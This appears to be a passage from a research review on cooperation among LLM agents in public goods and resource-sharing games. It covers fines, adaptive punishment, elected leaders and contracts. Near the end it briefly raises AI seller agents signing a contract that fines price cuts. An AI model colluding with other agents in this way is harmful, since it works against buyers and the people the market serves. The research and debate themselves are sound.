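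Other models use fines badly. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a four-player public goods game, without training them for the game. Allowing fines raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but lowered the models' by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens. At three of the six sizes, players who gave more received more punishment. The much larger Avalon-M1-Mini, trained in teams, kept contributing nearly everything when players could punish each other.

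Models can punish correctly when told whom to punish. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), some agents were assigned to punish both defectors and agents that failed to punish defectors, and they reliably identified both.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, trained small networks, not language models. Each agent learned which of another player's actions harmed it most and fined those actions in proportion to the harm. It also tracked whether the fines reduced defection, and punished less often when they did not. In their five-player public goods game, a contributor gives up 1 point and gets 0.6 back, so free riding saves 0.4 points. Fines from the four other players outweigh that saving once each fine exceeds 0.1. In practice, the agents cooperated fully when the fine was at least 0.3.

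Adjusting how often these agents punished made almost no difference when they played each other, but it saved points against opponents that never changed their behaviour. The method also avoids the second dilemma instead of solving it, because a fixed formula decides when an agent punishes. An agent free to choose might learn to leave the fining to others.

### Elected leaders

Leaders can help a group even if they can't punish anyone. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had eight prompted agents share a renewable resource for up to six cycles. Candidates proposed harvesting policies and the other agents voted, but everyone could ignore the winning policy. Across three models, groups with elected leaders harvested 55 per cent more in total than groups without leaders and lasted more than twice as long.

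The leader's values strongly affected how long groups lasted. With GPT-4o, groups without a leader lasted 1.9 cycles on average. Groups with a permanent leader lasted 5.8 cycles if the prompt made that leader prosocial, and 1.1 if it made the leader competitive. Groups with elected leaders lasted 4.5 cycles and shared the harvest less equally than groups under a permanent prosocial leader. But elections protected groups from competitive leaders, because voters usually preferred candidates who put the group first.

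### Whether rules make prosocial training unnecessary

The best argument for relying on rules is that a developer cannot train other companies' agents. A contract can make cooperation worthwhile for an agent whatever its values, and *CoopEval* achieved most of the possible gain with models instructed to be selfish. Cooperation that benefits the cooperator also survives selection, while unconditional cooperators become less common wherever defectors go unpunished.

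But the rules worked only when agents used them well. Someone had to propose a sensible contract, the stronger party had to sign it, and punishers had to choose the right target. Caring about the group may help agents do all of this, but no experiment here compared prosocially trained and untrained language models under the same rules. Such a comparison would show whether training still helps once a good contract is available, and whether trained agents are more willing to propose and enforce one.

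Tewolde and colleagues warn that rules can also protect the wrong people. The two sellers in the earlier pricing example could sign a contract that fines whoever cuts prices. Preventing such collusion requires either agents that refuse to sign or a further rule that protects buyers.

Many encounters have no enforcer. Two agents may meet once, under names they can discard, and exchange something whose quality neither can check until later. Contracts and reputations don't help much in such cases, so cooperation depends on the agents' dispositions.
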